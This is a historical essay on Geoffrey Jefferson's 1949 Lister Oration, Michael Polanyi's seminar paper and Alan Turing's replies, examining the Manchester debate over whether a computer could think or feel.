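# Michael Polanyi and Geoffrey Jefferson's 1949 Lister Oration on mechanical minds

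## Manchester in 1949: the people, the computer and the meetings

In 1949 two professors at the University of Manchester argued against the idea that a computer could match a human mind. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, gave the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons in London on 9 June. The *British Medical Journal* printed his lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", on 25 June. He would not call a machine the equal of a brain unless it had feelings and knew what it did. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned philosopher, spoke on 27 October at a seminar in the university's philosophy department. He argued that nobody can fully describe a mind in explicit rules. The mathematician Alan Turing, who worked on the university's computer, disagreed with both men and answered them in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the 1950 paper that proposed the Turing test.

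In *Can machines think?*, Bernardo Gonçalves groups Polanyi and Jefferson with the physicist Douglas Hartree as "conservative thinkers" who tried to set boundaries to Turing's claims. Polanyi and Jefferson both opposed Turing, but it is less clear that they had much else in common.

### Two professors and a reader

Jefferson (1886–1961) was 63 when he gave the lecture, and two years from retirement. He had studied medicine at Manchester, where the anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith drew his interest to the nervous system, and he learned much of his surgery in the First World War. In 1917, while a surgeon at the Anglo-Russian Hospital in Petrograd, he gave his first paper wholly about the nervous system, on removing a bullet from a patient's cerebellum. He later specialised in head injuries in France. According to the University of Manchester Library's *Papers of and relating to Sir Geoffrey Jefferson*,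 the chair he took at Manchester in 1939 was the first in neurosurgery in England. From 1945 he also directed the university's Neurological Laboratories. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1947, which was rare for a surgeon, and in 1948 he received the Lister Medal, which came with the oration.

Polanyi (1891–1976) had also begun as a doctor. He qualified in Budapest in 1913 and served as a medical officer in the Austro-Hungarian army, so he and Jefferson spent the war on opposite sides. While serving, he worked on adsorption, the way gas molecules cling to a solid surface, which earned him a doctorate in chemistry. By the end of the 1920s he was among the leading physical chemists in Germany, as Cash (1996) relates in *Guide to the Papers of Michael Polanyi*. In 1933, as attacks on Jewish scholars grew, he left Berlin for a chair of physical chemistry that Manchester had created for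 him.

He then moved away from laboratory work because of his interest in politics. He wrote against the Soviet economy, and in 1941 he helped to found a society that opposed the central planning of science. To explain why planning would do harm, he needed an account of how scientists make discoveries, and he came to think that discovery depends mainly on the individual scientist's judgement and beliefs. In 1948, with some support from Dorothy Emmet, the professor of philosophy, he moved to a new chair of social studies. His main philosophical book, *Personal Knowledge*, was published nine years after the seminar met.

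Turing (1912–1954) was by far the youngest of the three and held the lowest rank. In 1936 he had described, on paper, a universal machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if given a suitable table of instructions. After the war he led the design of an electronic version, the Automatic Computing Engine, at the National Physical Laboratory near London. Max Newman, Manchester's professor of pure mathematics, had meanwhile won a Royal Society grant for computer research. He offered Turing a readership in mathematics, a senior post below professor, and the deputy directorship of the Computing Laboratory. Newman's son recalled in Communications of the ACM that Turing took up the post in 1948 and became the family's most frequent guest.

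### The computer and the "electronic brain"

A stored-program computer keeps its list of instructions in the same memory as the numbers it works on. The machine reads an instruction, carries it out (subtracting one stored number from another, say) and goes on to the next, unless the instruction sends it elsewhere in the list because of a result it has just obtained. Operators of earlier electronic calculators had to reset switches and cables for each new kind of problem, but with a stored program they only had to load a different list.

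A program can also change its own instructions, because they are stored in memory as numbers. This mattered a great deal to Turing. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing said that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that letting it "alter its own instructions" provided the mechanism. Anyone who thought a computer only repeats what its makers put into it would have to account for this.

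The Manchester computer was modest. The engineers F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn had found a way to store binary digits as spots of electric charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. Their small trial computer, the "Baby", ran its first program on 21 June 1948. It had room for 32 numbers or instructions, its only arithmetical operation was subtraction, and it took 52 minutes to find the highest proper factor of 2^18. By the middle of 1949 the engineers had enlarged it into the Manchester Mark 1. On the night of 16 June, a week after the Lister Oration, the Mark 1 ran for nine hours without an error, searching for Mersenne primes, which are prime numbers one less than a power of two. The machine could do arithmetic quickly and for long stretches, and the quarrel of 1949 was about what its successors might do.

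Jefferson knew of the Baby, according to the entry for *The mind of mechanical man* in an online bibliography of medical history. He could also read about such machines in the newspapers, which had been calling them "electronic brains" for some years. The phrase gave readers a quick picture of machines that did long calculations unattended and chose each step according to the last result, work readers had known only people to do. Scientists had encouraged the comparison. In late 1946 the director of the National Physical Laboratory told BBC listeners that Turing had worked out how far a machine might "imitate the processes of thought". That November Turing told the *Daily Telegraph* that in perhaps thirty years it would be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man.

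Hartree, who had helped Newman to get his grant, thought the phrase did damage. In a letter to *The Times* in November 1946, he insisted that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" (quoted in Gonçalves, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, 2024). He repeated the complaint in a book published in the same month as the Lister Oration, but allowed there that someone might yet build equipment able to learn.

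*Cybernetics* (1948) made the comparison of brain and machine a public subject. In it, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single science. Gonçalves argues that Jefferson chose the title of his Lister Oration in response to Wiener and to the computers then being built.

*The Times* reported the lecture the next day and asked the Computing Laboratory for a comment. Turing gave one, adding that research at Manchester would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself. His biographer Andrew Hodges points out in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that this was not the laboratory's official purpose, and that neither Newman nor Williams would have said it.

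### The October seminar

Four months later the philosophers brought the parties together. Emmet, a scholar of the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, organised the meeting, and Gonçalves says Polanyi helped with the invitations. Polanyi dated his paper, "Can the mind be represented by a machine?", 13 September and sent it to Newman and Turing weeks before the meeting. A letter of 19 September between Newman and Polanyi survives among Polanyi's papers, and its date suggests that the argument may have begun by post. Someone also wrote objections on a copy of the paper. Blum (2010), who published the paper in *Michael Polanyi*, thinks the handwriting could be Turing's.

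The mathematicians at the meeting on Thursday 27 October included Newman, Turing, the statistician Maurice Bartlett and the algebraist Bernhard Neumann. Jefferson and J. Z. Young, a zoologist and neurophysiologist, brought expertise on the brain. Wolfe Mays, a young lecturer in philosophy, also attended, as did a man from the research side of the chemical company ICI, whose name the minute-taker recorded as "Hewell" with a question mark. The minutes don't name Williams or Kilburn, who had built the computer, so they seem to have taken no part in the discussion.

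The first session dealt with Polanyi's paper, which takes up only five short entries in the minutes. After a break, the meeting resumed at 6.40 p.m. with three questions from Emmet: how good the analogy between machine and brain was, how physiology bore on it, and whether there were limits to the operations a machine could perform. Much of the discussion that followed was about nerve tissue. Young admitted that no collaboration so far had enabled him to ask the right questions. He described an octopus that, after one group of cells was removed, remembered a simple trick for five or six minutes instead of the normal eight to ten days. Newman advised the physiologists to start, as the early atomists had, from a "billiard ball" hypothesis that was obviously wrong but gave them a point of departure. The discussion returned to rules and minds only late in the evening, when Turing and Polanyi had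 their longest recorded exchange. The meeting closed with Young sketching star-shaped arrangements of nerve cells while Turing questioned him about them.

Nearly all of this comes from a single five-page typescript that an anonymous member of the philosophy department headed "Rough draft". Mays kept a copy and passed it to Hodges, who put it online as *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*. Mays also passed it to the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited the transcript *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. Blum used another copy, which Polanyi had kept.

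The draft minutes are rough. Several speakers appear only as a row of dots. Blum suggests that the minute-taker dropped Turing's name from one entry, so Polanyi seems to hold the view he was attacking. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi remembered Turing explaining to the meeting how a machine could go on adding new axioms to its own system, but the minutes record no such speech. They are good evidence of who came and which subjects came up, but much weaker evidence of exact wording or of what somebody did not say.

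### A further evening

The argument went on at least once more. Jonathan Swinton, who has written a book on Turing's Manchester years, found a note from Jules Yule Bogue to the American neurologist Warren McCulloch and published it in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*. Bogue ran ICI's drugs division and lived near Newman. A few days earlier, he wrote, he had spent an "amusing evening discussion" with Turing, Williams, Newman, Polanyi, Jefferson and Young, and he joked that a couple of computing machines "might have sorted the arguments out a bit". This time one of the computer's builders was present, and Bogue does not mention Emmet. (It is tempting to hear "Yule" in the "Hewell" of the October minutes, since both were ICI men with an interest in McCulloch's work, but that is a guess.)

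A second recollection comes from a letter Jefferson wrote to Turing's mother after Turing's death. He described a night when Turing and Young came to dinner at his house after a meeting in the philosophy department. Some time after midnight Turing set off home on his bicycle through what Jefferson called "the same winter's rain".

Gonçalves connected these two pieces of evidence and dated both to December 1949. He reasons that Bogue's note was a Christmas greeting and that winter rain does not fall in October. His 2024 paper presents this inference as fact, describing a second session of the seminar in December. If the note is from Christmas 1949, it is reasonable to infer that some discussion took place that month, but the dinner is harder to date. Bogue does not say where his evening was held or that anyone dined with Jefferson afterwards. The October seminar also ran into the evening with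 Young present, and a man looking back after several years might well call a wet Manchester night in late October wintry. Gonçalves also argues that Jefferson and Turing's liveliest talk must have come later because the October minutes show no exchange between them, but the minutes do include a short one.

### What connects Polanyi and Jefferson

On this evidence Polanyi and Jefferson were in the same room at least twice, in October and on Bogue's evening. They are also connected by a typescript among Polanyi's papers in Chicago, headed "Jefferson's last lecture", with notes on a talk about the working of the human mind. Jefferson gave three public lectures on that subject at the university early in 1952, on Tuesdays at seven, for a fee of two shillings and sixpence. The notes are dated 11 February, but the flyer announced the last lecture for the 12th, so somebody probably mistook the day.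 Blum assumes that Polanyi typed the notes himself, because the spelling and some of the phrasing look like the work of someone whose first language was not English. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that Polanyi attended the lecture.

Polanyi filed the notes in an alphabetical set of folders, where he kept extracts from authors he might want when writing, along with comments on them. The list in Cash includes Jefferson, so Polanyi thought him worth keeping for reference, at least by 1952.

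No letter between Polanyi and Jefferson has been found, nor any comment by either on the other's argument. The index in Cash's guide lists letters from Emmet and Newman but none from Jefferson, though the index is selective. The University of Manchester Library names many of Jefferson's correspondents, most of them fellow neurosurgeons, but not Polanyi. The summary of the small group of letters in the Bodleian Libraries' *Papers of Sir Geoffrey Jefferson* does not name him either. Both men's contact with Turing is better documented. Polanyi inscribed an offprint to him "with best thanks", and Turing owned a copy of the Lister Oration, marked in his own pencil, which Gonçalves believes Jefferson gave him. The Manchester collection of Jefferson's papers contains 563 items and may still include a letter to or from Polanyi.

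## Jefferson's demand that a machine feel and know what it writes

Turing drew heavy pencil lines beside two passages in his copy of the Lister Oration, with most of Jefferson's argument between them. Gonçalves reports that Darren Abramson examined the copy and found one line beside Jefferson's account of Descartes and the other beside his demand that a machine feel what it writes.

Jefferson opened by complaining, as Gonçalves relates in *Irony with a Point* (2023), that "the physicists and mathematicians" were invading a subject that had long belonged to medicine, the relation of brain to mind. He felt gently pushed to accept a great likeness between electronic machines and the nervous system. He did not object to the engineers. He thanked Williams for explaining the computer to him, and observed that most builders of such machines claimed only an analogy with the brain and that Williams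 did not claim even that. He worried about people who knew less and would go to "great lengths of fantasy".

The catalogue entry for Turing's copy, the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/44*, confirms that Jefferson gave the lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons in London. Some accounts place it in Manchester, probably because Jefferson and the computer were both there. A timeline from the publisher O'Reilly lists it as "Manchester University's Lister Oration", and History of Information's *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain* marks it on a map of Manchester.

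### Descartes and the talking machine

In 1637 René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a machine in human shape from a human being. Jefferson retold his answer, and Gonçalves (2020) finds the retelling accurate in *Machines will think*, a thesis that reprints the lecture's main passages. Descartes thought that nobody could tell a good enough mechanical monkey from a live one, but that a mechanical person could always be detected. It could not use words to declare its thoughts, and it would act without knowing what it was doing, because its maker would have designed each part for one particular action.

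Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words. It might ask what someone wanted when he touched it in one spot, and cry out that it hurt when he touched it in another. A parrot can do something similar by repeating what people have taught it. But Descartes could not conceive of a machine that varied its words enough to answer "the sense of all that could be said in its presence". His test is therefore whether the machine's answers make sense in a long enough conversation about enough subjects, which is a test of behaviour.

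The machines Descartes knew were the water-driven figures in Renaissance gardens, which needed a separate mechanism for each movement. Jefferson knew that a stored-program computer does not, because he told his audience that programming could put the machine's "facilities" in any order without rebuilding it. He therefore needed another reason to think that machines would fall short. One reason he gave, close to Hartree's, was that the machine answers only the problems people give it, by a method its operator has arranged beforehand. This was a fair description of the Manchester computer in June 1949, but it is less convincing against a machine that alters its own instructions, which Turing had already proposed.

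Jefferson also rejected Descartes's explanation of how people differ from machines. Descartes thought people had an immaterial mind that acted on the body through the brain's pineal gland. Jefferson preferred the view of the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who concluded in 1870 that thoughts express "molecular changes in the matter of life". Gonçalves describes Jefferson's position as the view that intelligence emerges from the animal nervous system. On this view animals have minds too, and Jefferson said that nobody should now hesitate to credit them with conscious mental processes.

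Jefferson granted that much of what goes on in our heads is wordless, but he held that conceptual thinking requires words. He located the "sudden and mysterious leap" from the highest animal to man in the speech areas of the brain, and said that Descartes should have put the soul there.

Jefferson thus drew two boundaries where Descartes drew one. Speech separates people from animals, and a living brain separates both from machines. If somebody built a machine that could hold a conversation, only its lack of a living brain would separate it from people.

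### Nerves, hormones and a mechanical tortoise

Jefferson accepted much of the comparison between nerves and circuits. He thought a machine might solve problems in logic, since logic and mathematics were "much the same thing". According to the minutes in Turing, he later admitted at the October seminar that the respiratory system was mechanical, "but not 'Mind'". In Gonçalves's summary, he objected to a closer comparison because the nervous impulse is a continuous signal and is electro-chemical, not simply electrical.

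These differences are real, but their implications are not obvious. A clock can show the same time whether it runs on a spring or a falling weight. To show that the chemistry mattered, Jefferson had to identify an effect on thought that wiring alone would not produce, so he turned to hormones.

Glands release hormones into the blood, which carries them to the brain and the rest of the body. Even a complete diagram of nerve connections would leave these hormones out. Jefferson said that nobody could explain animals or people from the nerves alone, because hormones complicate the picture so much and emotion so strongly colours what they think. He added that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that are often inexplicable. On this account, fear or lovesickness changes a person's thinking itself, rather than just adding a feeling to the thoughts they would have had when calm. This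 seems to me a good objection to thinking of the brain as a set of switches, but the wrong way to put a limit on machines in general.

A designer could give a program a variable that rises and falls and affects many of its steps at once. Jefferson would probably answer that the variable would only represent a hormone, and that the machine would not feel afraid.

Jefferson's example of an imitation that falls short was a tortoise. Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain, was known for his electromechanical tortoises, which Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* dates to 1949. Newspapers had reported the story earlier. The New Zealand Press Association's report from London, *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities*, describes a toy with miniature microphones, photo-electric cells and temperature sensors. Jefferson wrote that Walter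 had "proposed" the tortoise, and his version resembles the one in the news report. In his account, it would move away from bright light, cold and damp, and loud noises would seem to frighten it. In favourable conditions a good demonstrator might persuade credulous people that it was a real tortoise, but Jefferson imagined that another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

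The joke works because the real tortoise judges the toy more strictly than the audience does, since it spends longer with the toy and wants more from it. But the tortoise still judges by what the toy does, so a better toy might satisfy it for longer. If the toy fails because it cannot breed, that is a limit of its body and tells us little about whether it has a mind.

Gonçalves gives the passage more importance. He thinks Jefferson claimed that machines without sex hormones could never imitate the behaviour of men and women, and that Turing answered him by putting the imitation of gender into his 1950 test. The two ideas fit together, but Turing's pencil lines are beside the passages on Descartes and the sonnet, and he never mentioned the tortoise in his reply.

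### The sonnet and the concerto

On the last page of the printed lecture, Jefferson wrote that he would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could produce a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not through a chance arrangement of symbols. It would also have to "know that it had written it". He added that no mechanism could "feel (and not merely artificially signal, an easy contrivance)" pleasure in its successes, grieve when its valves fused, enjoy flattery, suffer over its mistakes, be charmed by sex, or lose its temper when it could not get its way.

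Jefferson made three demands here without separating them. The machine must produce the work, do so because of what it feels, and know that it has done so.

Behaviour can show that a machine has produced a sonnet, and people can judge the sonnet as they would any other. They can also rule out luck by asking for twenty more sonnets or a new ending to the first. That would not show that the machine wrote from feeling, though. Jefferson contrasted a poem that comes from emotion with one that comes from chance, but a machine might write by a reliable method that involves neither. A competent poet can likewise write a sonnet for a stranger's wedding without being moved by it, although Jefferson could say that the poet has been moved at other times and draws on that.

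Whether the machine wrote *because of* feelings depends on causes inside it. Its behaviour might provide some evidence, for example if its poems changed in a consistent way after a success or a failure. But given his remark about signalling, Jefferson could dismiss any sign of pleasure or grief from a machine as a contrivance. Wolfe Mays, the philosophy lecturer who attended the October seminar, made a similar point in a 1952 article that cites the lecture. If a machine repeated "I feel toothache", Mays wrote, we would not give the words the significance they have from a person, and we might suspect a gramophone record inside. A few unexpected questions would expose a gramophone record, but good answers to them would not settle whether a machine had ever had a toothache.

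Jefferson did not apply such a strict rule to animals, which cannot write sonnets or say what they feel. He could defend the difference on the grounds that a dog has a brain, nerves and glands much like ours. When a dog behaves as if it were in pain, both its behaviour and its body give us reason to believe that it is. With a machine we have only the behaviour. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine, but this leaves open what further evidence would be enough.

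Knowing that one has written a poem can mean being able to recognise it as one's own, explain why one word is better than another, and defend a line against criticism. Questions can test all of these abilities, a point Turing used in 1950. Knowing can also mean being aware of having written the poem, as a person is aware of a memory. If Jefferson meant awareness, his demand for knowledge faces the same difficulty as his demand for feeling.

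In the passage itself, Jefferson asserted that no mechanism could feel and gave examples. The earlier pages supply something of an argument. Thoughts come from molecular changes in living matter, emotions depend partly on hormones, and a computer made of valves has neither living matter nor hormones. A computer therefore lacks the things that produce feeling in animals. This shows that it cannot feel only if nothing else could produce feeling, and the passages that Gonçalves reprints offer no reason to believe that. Jefferson's use of Huxley also weakens his case, because if molecular changes can produce a thought, then at least one physical process can do so, and Jefferson needed to explain why no others could. He had given a reason to doubt that the computers of 1949 felt anything, but had not shown that feeling was impossible for every mechanism.

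### The political and religious warning

Jefferson thought the comparison was dangerous as well as mistaken. He warned that the idea of "thinking like machines" lent itself to "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious beliefs that had been "mainstays of social conduct". Gonçalves connects the warning with the Cold War. If that is right, Soviet communism is the most likely among the dogmas Jefferson meant. Gonçalves also records an earlier political warning from Hartree, who told the *Daily Telegraph* in November 1946 that the recent fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism".

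The harm a belief might do is not evidence that it is false. Jefferson's position also fits badly with the religious half of his warning. He had just rejected Descartes's immaterial mind in favor of Huxley's molecular account, which a believer might have found at least as unsettling as a calculating machine in Manchester.

### The exchange in the newspapers

*The Times* reported the oration on 10 June under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and quoted the sonnet passage. Newman, who directed the Computing Laboratory, was flying back from Belfast on the day the paper wanted a reply. Turing had no telephone, so *The Times* sent him a telegram asking him to call, and interviewed him when he did. These details come from a letter, quoted by Gonçalves, that Newman's wife, the writer Lyn Irvine, sent to a friend on 24 June. She called Turing "wildly innocent about the ways of reporters"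 and said that he stammered badly when nervous.

Turing's answer appeared on 11 June. Gonçalves gives the headline as "Calculus to Sonnet", while Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, lists an item on the same page as "The Mechanical Brain", so one may have been a sub-heading of the other. Turing told the reporter that the present machine was "only a foretaste of what is to come" and that people might need years of experience with it before they knew what it could do. But he saw no reason why it could not enter any field "normally covered by the human intellect" and eventually compete there on equal terms.

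Turing then responded to Jefferson's example, saying, "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets." He granted that the comparison was perhaps slightly unfair, since a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

Readers of a sonnet about love or old age bring their own experience to it. If a machine had experiences and wrote about them, human readers would be badly placed to judge the result, much as a machine would be badly placed to judge a poem about growing old. In that sense Turing's joke has a point, because a poem that does not move people might still mean something to another kind of reader. But the joke fails as an argument against Jefferson because it assumes a machine that can appreciate poetry, and Jefferson denied that there could be one. It also reverses Jefferson's tortoise example, in which a real animal judged a mechanical one, by having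 a machine judge a machine's work. Turing may not have known of the tortoise, since the full lecture was not yet in print.

In his serious remarks, Turing rejected a limit on what machines could produce. He did not say that a machine would feel anything or know it had written a poem. Jefferson's limit concerned the feelings behind the work, so both men could have been right.

Irvine wrote that the printed remarks came as "a great shock" to Turing and to her husband. She described them as "attributed" to Turing, which leaves open whether the reporter had polished them. Gonçalves thinks the reporter probably hadn't, because the wit is so characteristic of Turing. The popular papers followed *The Times*, and a local sub-editor rang the Newmans at midnight on the Friday. By Sunday Newman was gruff, and when he asked one caller what he wanted, the man replied, "Only to photograph your brain."

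Newman's letter to *The Times* appeared on 14 June. Irvine said Newman was trying to clear things up, and Gonçalves describes the letter as a sober clarification about electronic computing machines. Jones lists one more item headed "The Mechanical Brain", on 16 June. Newman also wrote a note for the *British Medical Journal*, which printed it in the same issue as Jefferson's lecture. He stressed the machine's mathematical uses and said programmers could make it play "a legally correct game of bridge, poker, or chess". This was a careful claim, since a machine could follow the rules and still play badly.

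The journal's editorial of 25 June quoted Newman with respect but criticised the larger predictions. It accepted that machines could symbolise certain processes of thought, but called it "merely bad logic" to infer that they would one day fall in love, write sonnets or rule their makers. The inference is bad, but Turing had not made it. He had said that he saw no reason to exclude any field, which is a weaker claim. The editorial also grouped writing sonnets with falling in love, though falling in love requires feeling and writing sonnets may not.

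The editorial then turned to Turing, misprinting his initials as "A. W.". It said he had not ruled out a machine writing a sonnet, though the sonnet might "require another machine to appreciate it", and added, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously." Turing had said only that another machine would appreciate the sonnet better.

Turing was surely joking about the sonnet's best reader, but he seems to have been serious about the rest, because he talked the same way when no reporter was present. In her letter, written the day before the editorial appeared, Irvine described listening in her garden as he and Newman chatted about the machine. Newman hoped to teach it to see a joke, and had a wager that he would beat it at chess. That did not trouble her, but she found it "most disturbing" when Turing described a later stage at which "we shan't understand how it does it, we'll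 have lost track".

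## Turing's reply to the argument from consciousness

Turing wrote his full answer to Jefferson early in 1950, and the philosophy journal *Mind* published it that October. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. A man and a woman exchange typewritten messages with an interrogator in another room. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify her. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he restated the game with a man competing against the machine.

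The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying "I never could write poetry." Plenty of people would say the same, so a machine could do well in the game without writing a sonnet.

Turing then answered nine objections. The fourth, which he called the argument from consciousness, was that a machine does not think unless it feels and is aware of what it does. He quoted Jefferson's sonnet passage at length and said it expressed the argument very well. Emmet, a philosopher, had raised the same objection in one sentence at the October seminar, and Blum finds it interesting that Turing credited Jefferson, a surgeon, instead.

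### The polite convention

If the argument is sound, the game is worthless as a test, because a machine could answer perfectly for hours and Jefferson could still say that it was only producing signals and felt nothing. Turing replied that on the most extreme version of this view, no behaviour counts as evidence, and you could know that a machine thinks only by being the machine and feeling yourself think. You could then describe your feelings to others, but they would have no reason to take any notice, because your description would only be more behaviour.

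If only being the machine could prove that it thinks, then only being a particular man could prove that he does. This is solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own. Turing allowed that it "may be the most logical view to hold", but said it makes conversation difficult, with A believing that only A thinks and B believing that only B does. Rather than keep arguing about it, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was sure that Jefferson was no solipsist, and concluded that he would probably accept the imitation game as a test.

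"Polite convention" is an odd name for our belief that other people think. Driving on the left is a convention because people could just as well have chosen the right, but few parents believe out of politeness that a crying child is in pain. If our belief in other minds were only a courtesy, we could extend it to a machine or withhold it without being mistaken either way. Turing may not have meant the phrase very seriously. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Gonçalves quotes, remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and thought he had written it more as propaganda than as philosophy.

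Turing's point is that we credit other people with minds without proof, and that we are right to do so. This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof from a machine, but it does not establish which machines, if any, deserve the same credit.

### Examining the sonnet-writer

Teachers use a viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing described this as his game with the rival player left out, and he imagined such an examination for a machine that had written a sonnet.

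The examiner starts with the first line, which compares someone to a summer's day, and asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, and it is right, because the line would be a syllable short. The examiner then offers "a winter's day", which does scan. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, an answer that requires knowing what people find flattering rather than knowing metre. The examiner then gets the machine to agree that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's genial old gentleman, reminds it of Christmas "in a way", and points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine says that it doesn't think the examiner is serious, and that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

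Turing took Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" to cover tricks such as a record of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to play it from time to time. A recording could not get through this kind of questioning. Turing did not know whether Jefferson would still call the machine's answers artificial signals, but he doubted that Jefferson would call them an easy contrivance.

Jefferson had also required the machine to know that it had written the poem. The viva tests part of that, and Turing said more in his reply to the fifth objection, that there are many things a machine will never do, such as be the subject of its own thought. He replied that when a machine is solving x² − 40x − 11 = 0, the equation is in some sense its subject matter. A machine could be its own subject matter in the same sense, he argued, if it helped to write its own programs or predicted the effect of changes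 in its own structure. He expected this in the near future.

Nothing in Turing's viva concerns the machine's own feelings. The machine says what people dislike being compared to, but never what it likes or dislikes itself. The examiner does not ask why it wrote the poem or whom it had in mind, which Jefferson would surely have asked first.

The line opens Shakespeare's eighteenth sonnet, so the machine is defending someone else's work. Turing probably wanted a line that every reader would recognise. He may also have been teasing Jefferson, who ended his lecture by siding with "the humanist Shakespeare rather than the mechanists" (quoted in García, 2024, *Thought experiments in the Jefferson-Turing controversy*).

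Turing closed the reply by acknowledging that he did not wish to suggest there was "no mystery about consciousness", and he saw something of a paradox in any attempt to localise it. But he did not think anyone had to solve such mysteries before answering the question in his paper. Jefferson may also have influenced the remark about localising. The Turing Archive keeps the Lister Oration in the same envelope as Jefferson's paper on Descartes and the localisation of the soul, printed in September 1949.

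### Bodies and other people

Turing's reply shows that Jefferson could not fairly ask a machine for a kind of proof that no person can give, but it does not show that a machine could be conscious. It also shifts from feeling, which Jefferson had asked for, to thinking. Someone could accept that a machine that passes the viva thinks and still doubt that it feels upset when its valves fuse.

Jefferson could also avoid the choice between solipsism and accepting the imitation game. We have reason to credit a dog with pain because its body is like ours. Other people's bodies are even more like ours, while a computer lacks this likeness. On this view, we can credit other people with minds without relying on Turing's polite convention that everyone thinks. The oration's pages on hormones and emotion suggest this position, and Turing was hardly fair to quote Jefferson's conclusion without them.

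In Turing's defence, people believed in each other's minds long before anyone knew what a brain was for. If Jefferson had operated on an old friend and found valves inside the skull, would he have decided that the friend had never been glad to see him? If he hesitated, he would be giving more weight to years of the friend's company than to anatomy. Jefferson could answer that those years carried weight only because he had taken the anatomy for granted. It is hard to say who is right, and the case may be too strange for intuitions about it to be reliable.

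Turing dealt with the body elsewhere in the paper. He agreed that chemistry matters in the nervous system at least as much as electricity. But Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a Victorian design for a computer, would have used wheels and no electricity, and with enough storage and time it could have done the same calculations as a modern machine. Turing concluded that anyone comparing computers with brains should look for similarities in function rather than material. He treated Jefferson's point that nerve signals are continuous as a separate objection, the seventh. As Gonçalves explains, Turing answered that a digital computer could imitate a continuous machine closely enough to escape detection in the game.

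Turing went further in a letter of about June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer. If statistics could describe how a neuron behaves, he wrote, a large enough computer could calculate samples of what a mechanism made of neurons would do. He expected the result to be "just another species of the thinking genus", not a man. Judging by this letter, Turing was not asking Jefferson to agree that "machine equals brain", which Jefferson had refused to do.

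All these arguments concern what a machine could do, so they answer Jefferson's biological argument only where it was a claim about behaviour. Turing did make one concession about the body. He thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that its inability to enjoy them would make it harder for a person and a machine to be friends in the way that two people are. Jefferson made a similar point with his tortoise, which found its mechanical double a puzzling companion.

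García attributes the disagreement to differing views on which science should have the last word. Jefferson cited the neurologist Hughlings Jackson in favour of inventing hypotheses, and Turing likewise wrote that conjectures "suggest useful lines of research". But Jefferson wanted only hints and analogies from mathematics, and expected medicine to supply the answer. Even an excellent performance by a machine in a viva would not have been medical evidence, so he probably would not have accepted the game as readily as Turing supposed.

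### What Turing took from the lecture

Turing named the Lister Oration in his paper, and the marked offprint shows how closely he read it. Gandy, one of Turing's executors, kept the offprint for decades, and it reached King's College, Cambridge, in 1996 through Gandy's own executor. Abramson found two passages marked in pencil, and both bear on Turing's reply. Turing quoted the passage about the sonnet. The other passage, about Descartes, starts with a parrot, and Turing's reply describes a viva as a way to detect pupils who have learnt "parrot fashion".

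The wording of the quotation also suggests that Turing worked from the printed lecture rather than the newspaper. In the *Times* version that Gonçalves gives, the machine must write "a sonnet or a concerto". Turing's quotation has "compose a concerto", as does the *British Medical Journal*.

Jefferson's lecture may have influenced Turing's choice of conversation as the test. In 1948 Turing had used chess in an imitation test. He wrote then that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a machine because it was "the most human", but he feared it depended too much on sense organs and movement. Gonçalves thinks Jefferson's emphasis on speech helped to change Turing's mind. The pencil line beside the Descartes passage makes this plausible. But Turing never gave his reasons, and he ended the 1950 paper by recommending that people try both chess and English.

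It is less clear when he read the lecture. Gonçalves says around Christmas 1949, but this depends on the uncertain date of the dinner at Jefferson's house.

### Hormones and the man who plays a woman

Gonçalves argues that Turing began with a man pretending to be a woman in order to reply to Jefferson on sex hormones. If a machine could learn to pass as a woman in conversation, hormones would not be needed to produce the behaviour that people associate with women. On this reading, the real woman in the game has the same role as the real tortoise in Jefferson's joke, since her presence is supposed to expose the impostor. Gonçalves adds that a gendered rival appears only in the 1950 test, not in those Turing described in 1948, 1951 and 1952.

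Turing owned the text in which Jefferson wrote about sex hormones and the tortoise. He quoted Jefferson's phrase "be charmed by sex", and his list of things people think machines will never do includes falling in love and making someone fall in love with them. He thought people held such opinions because they had seen only limited machines so far.

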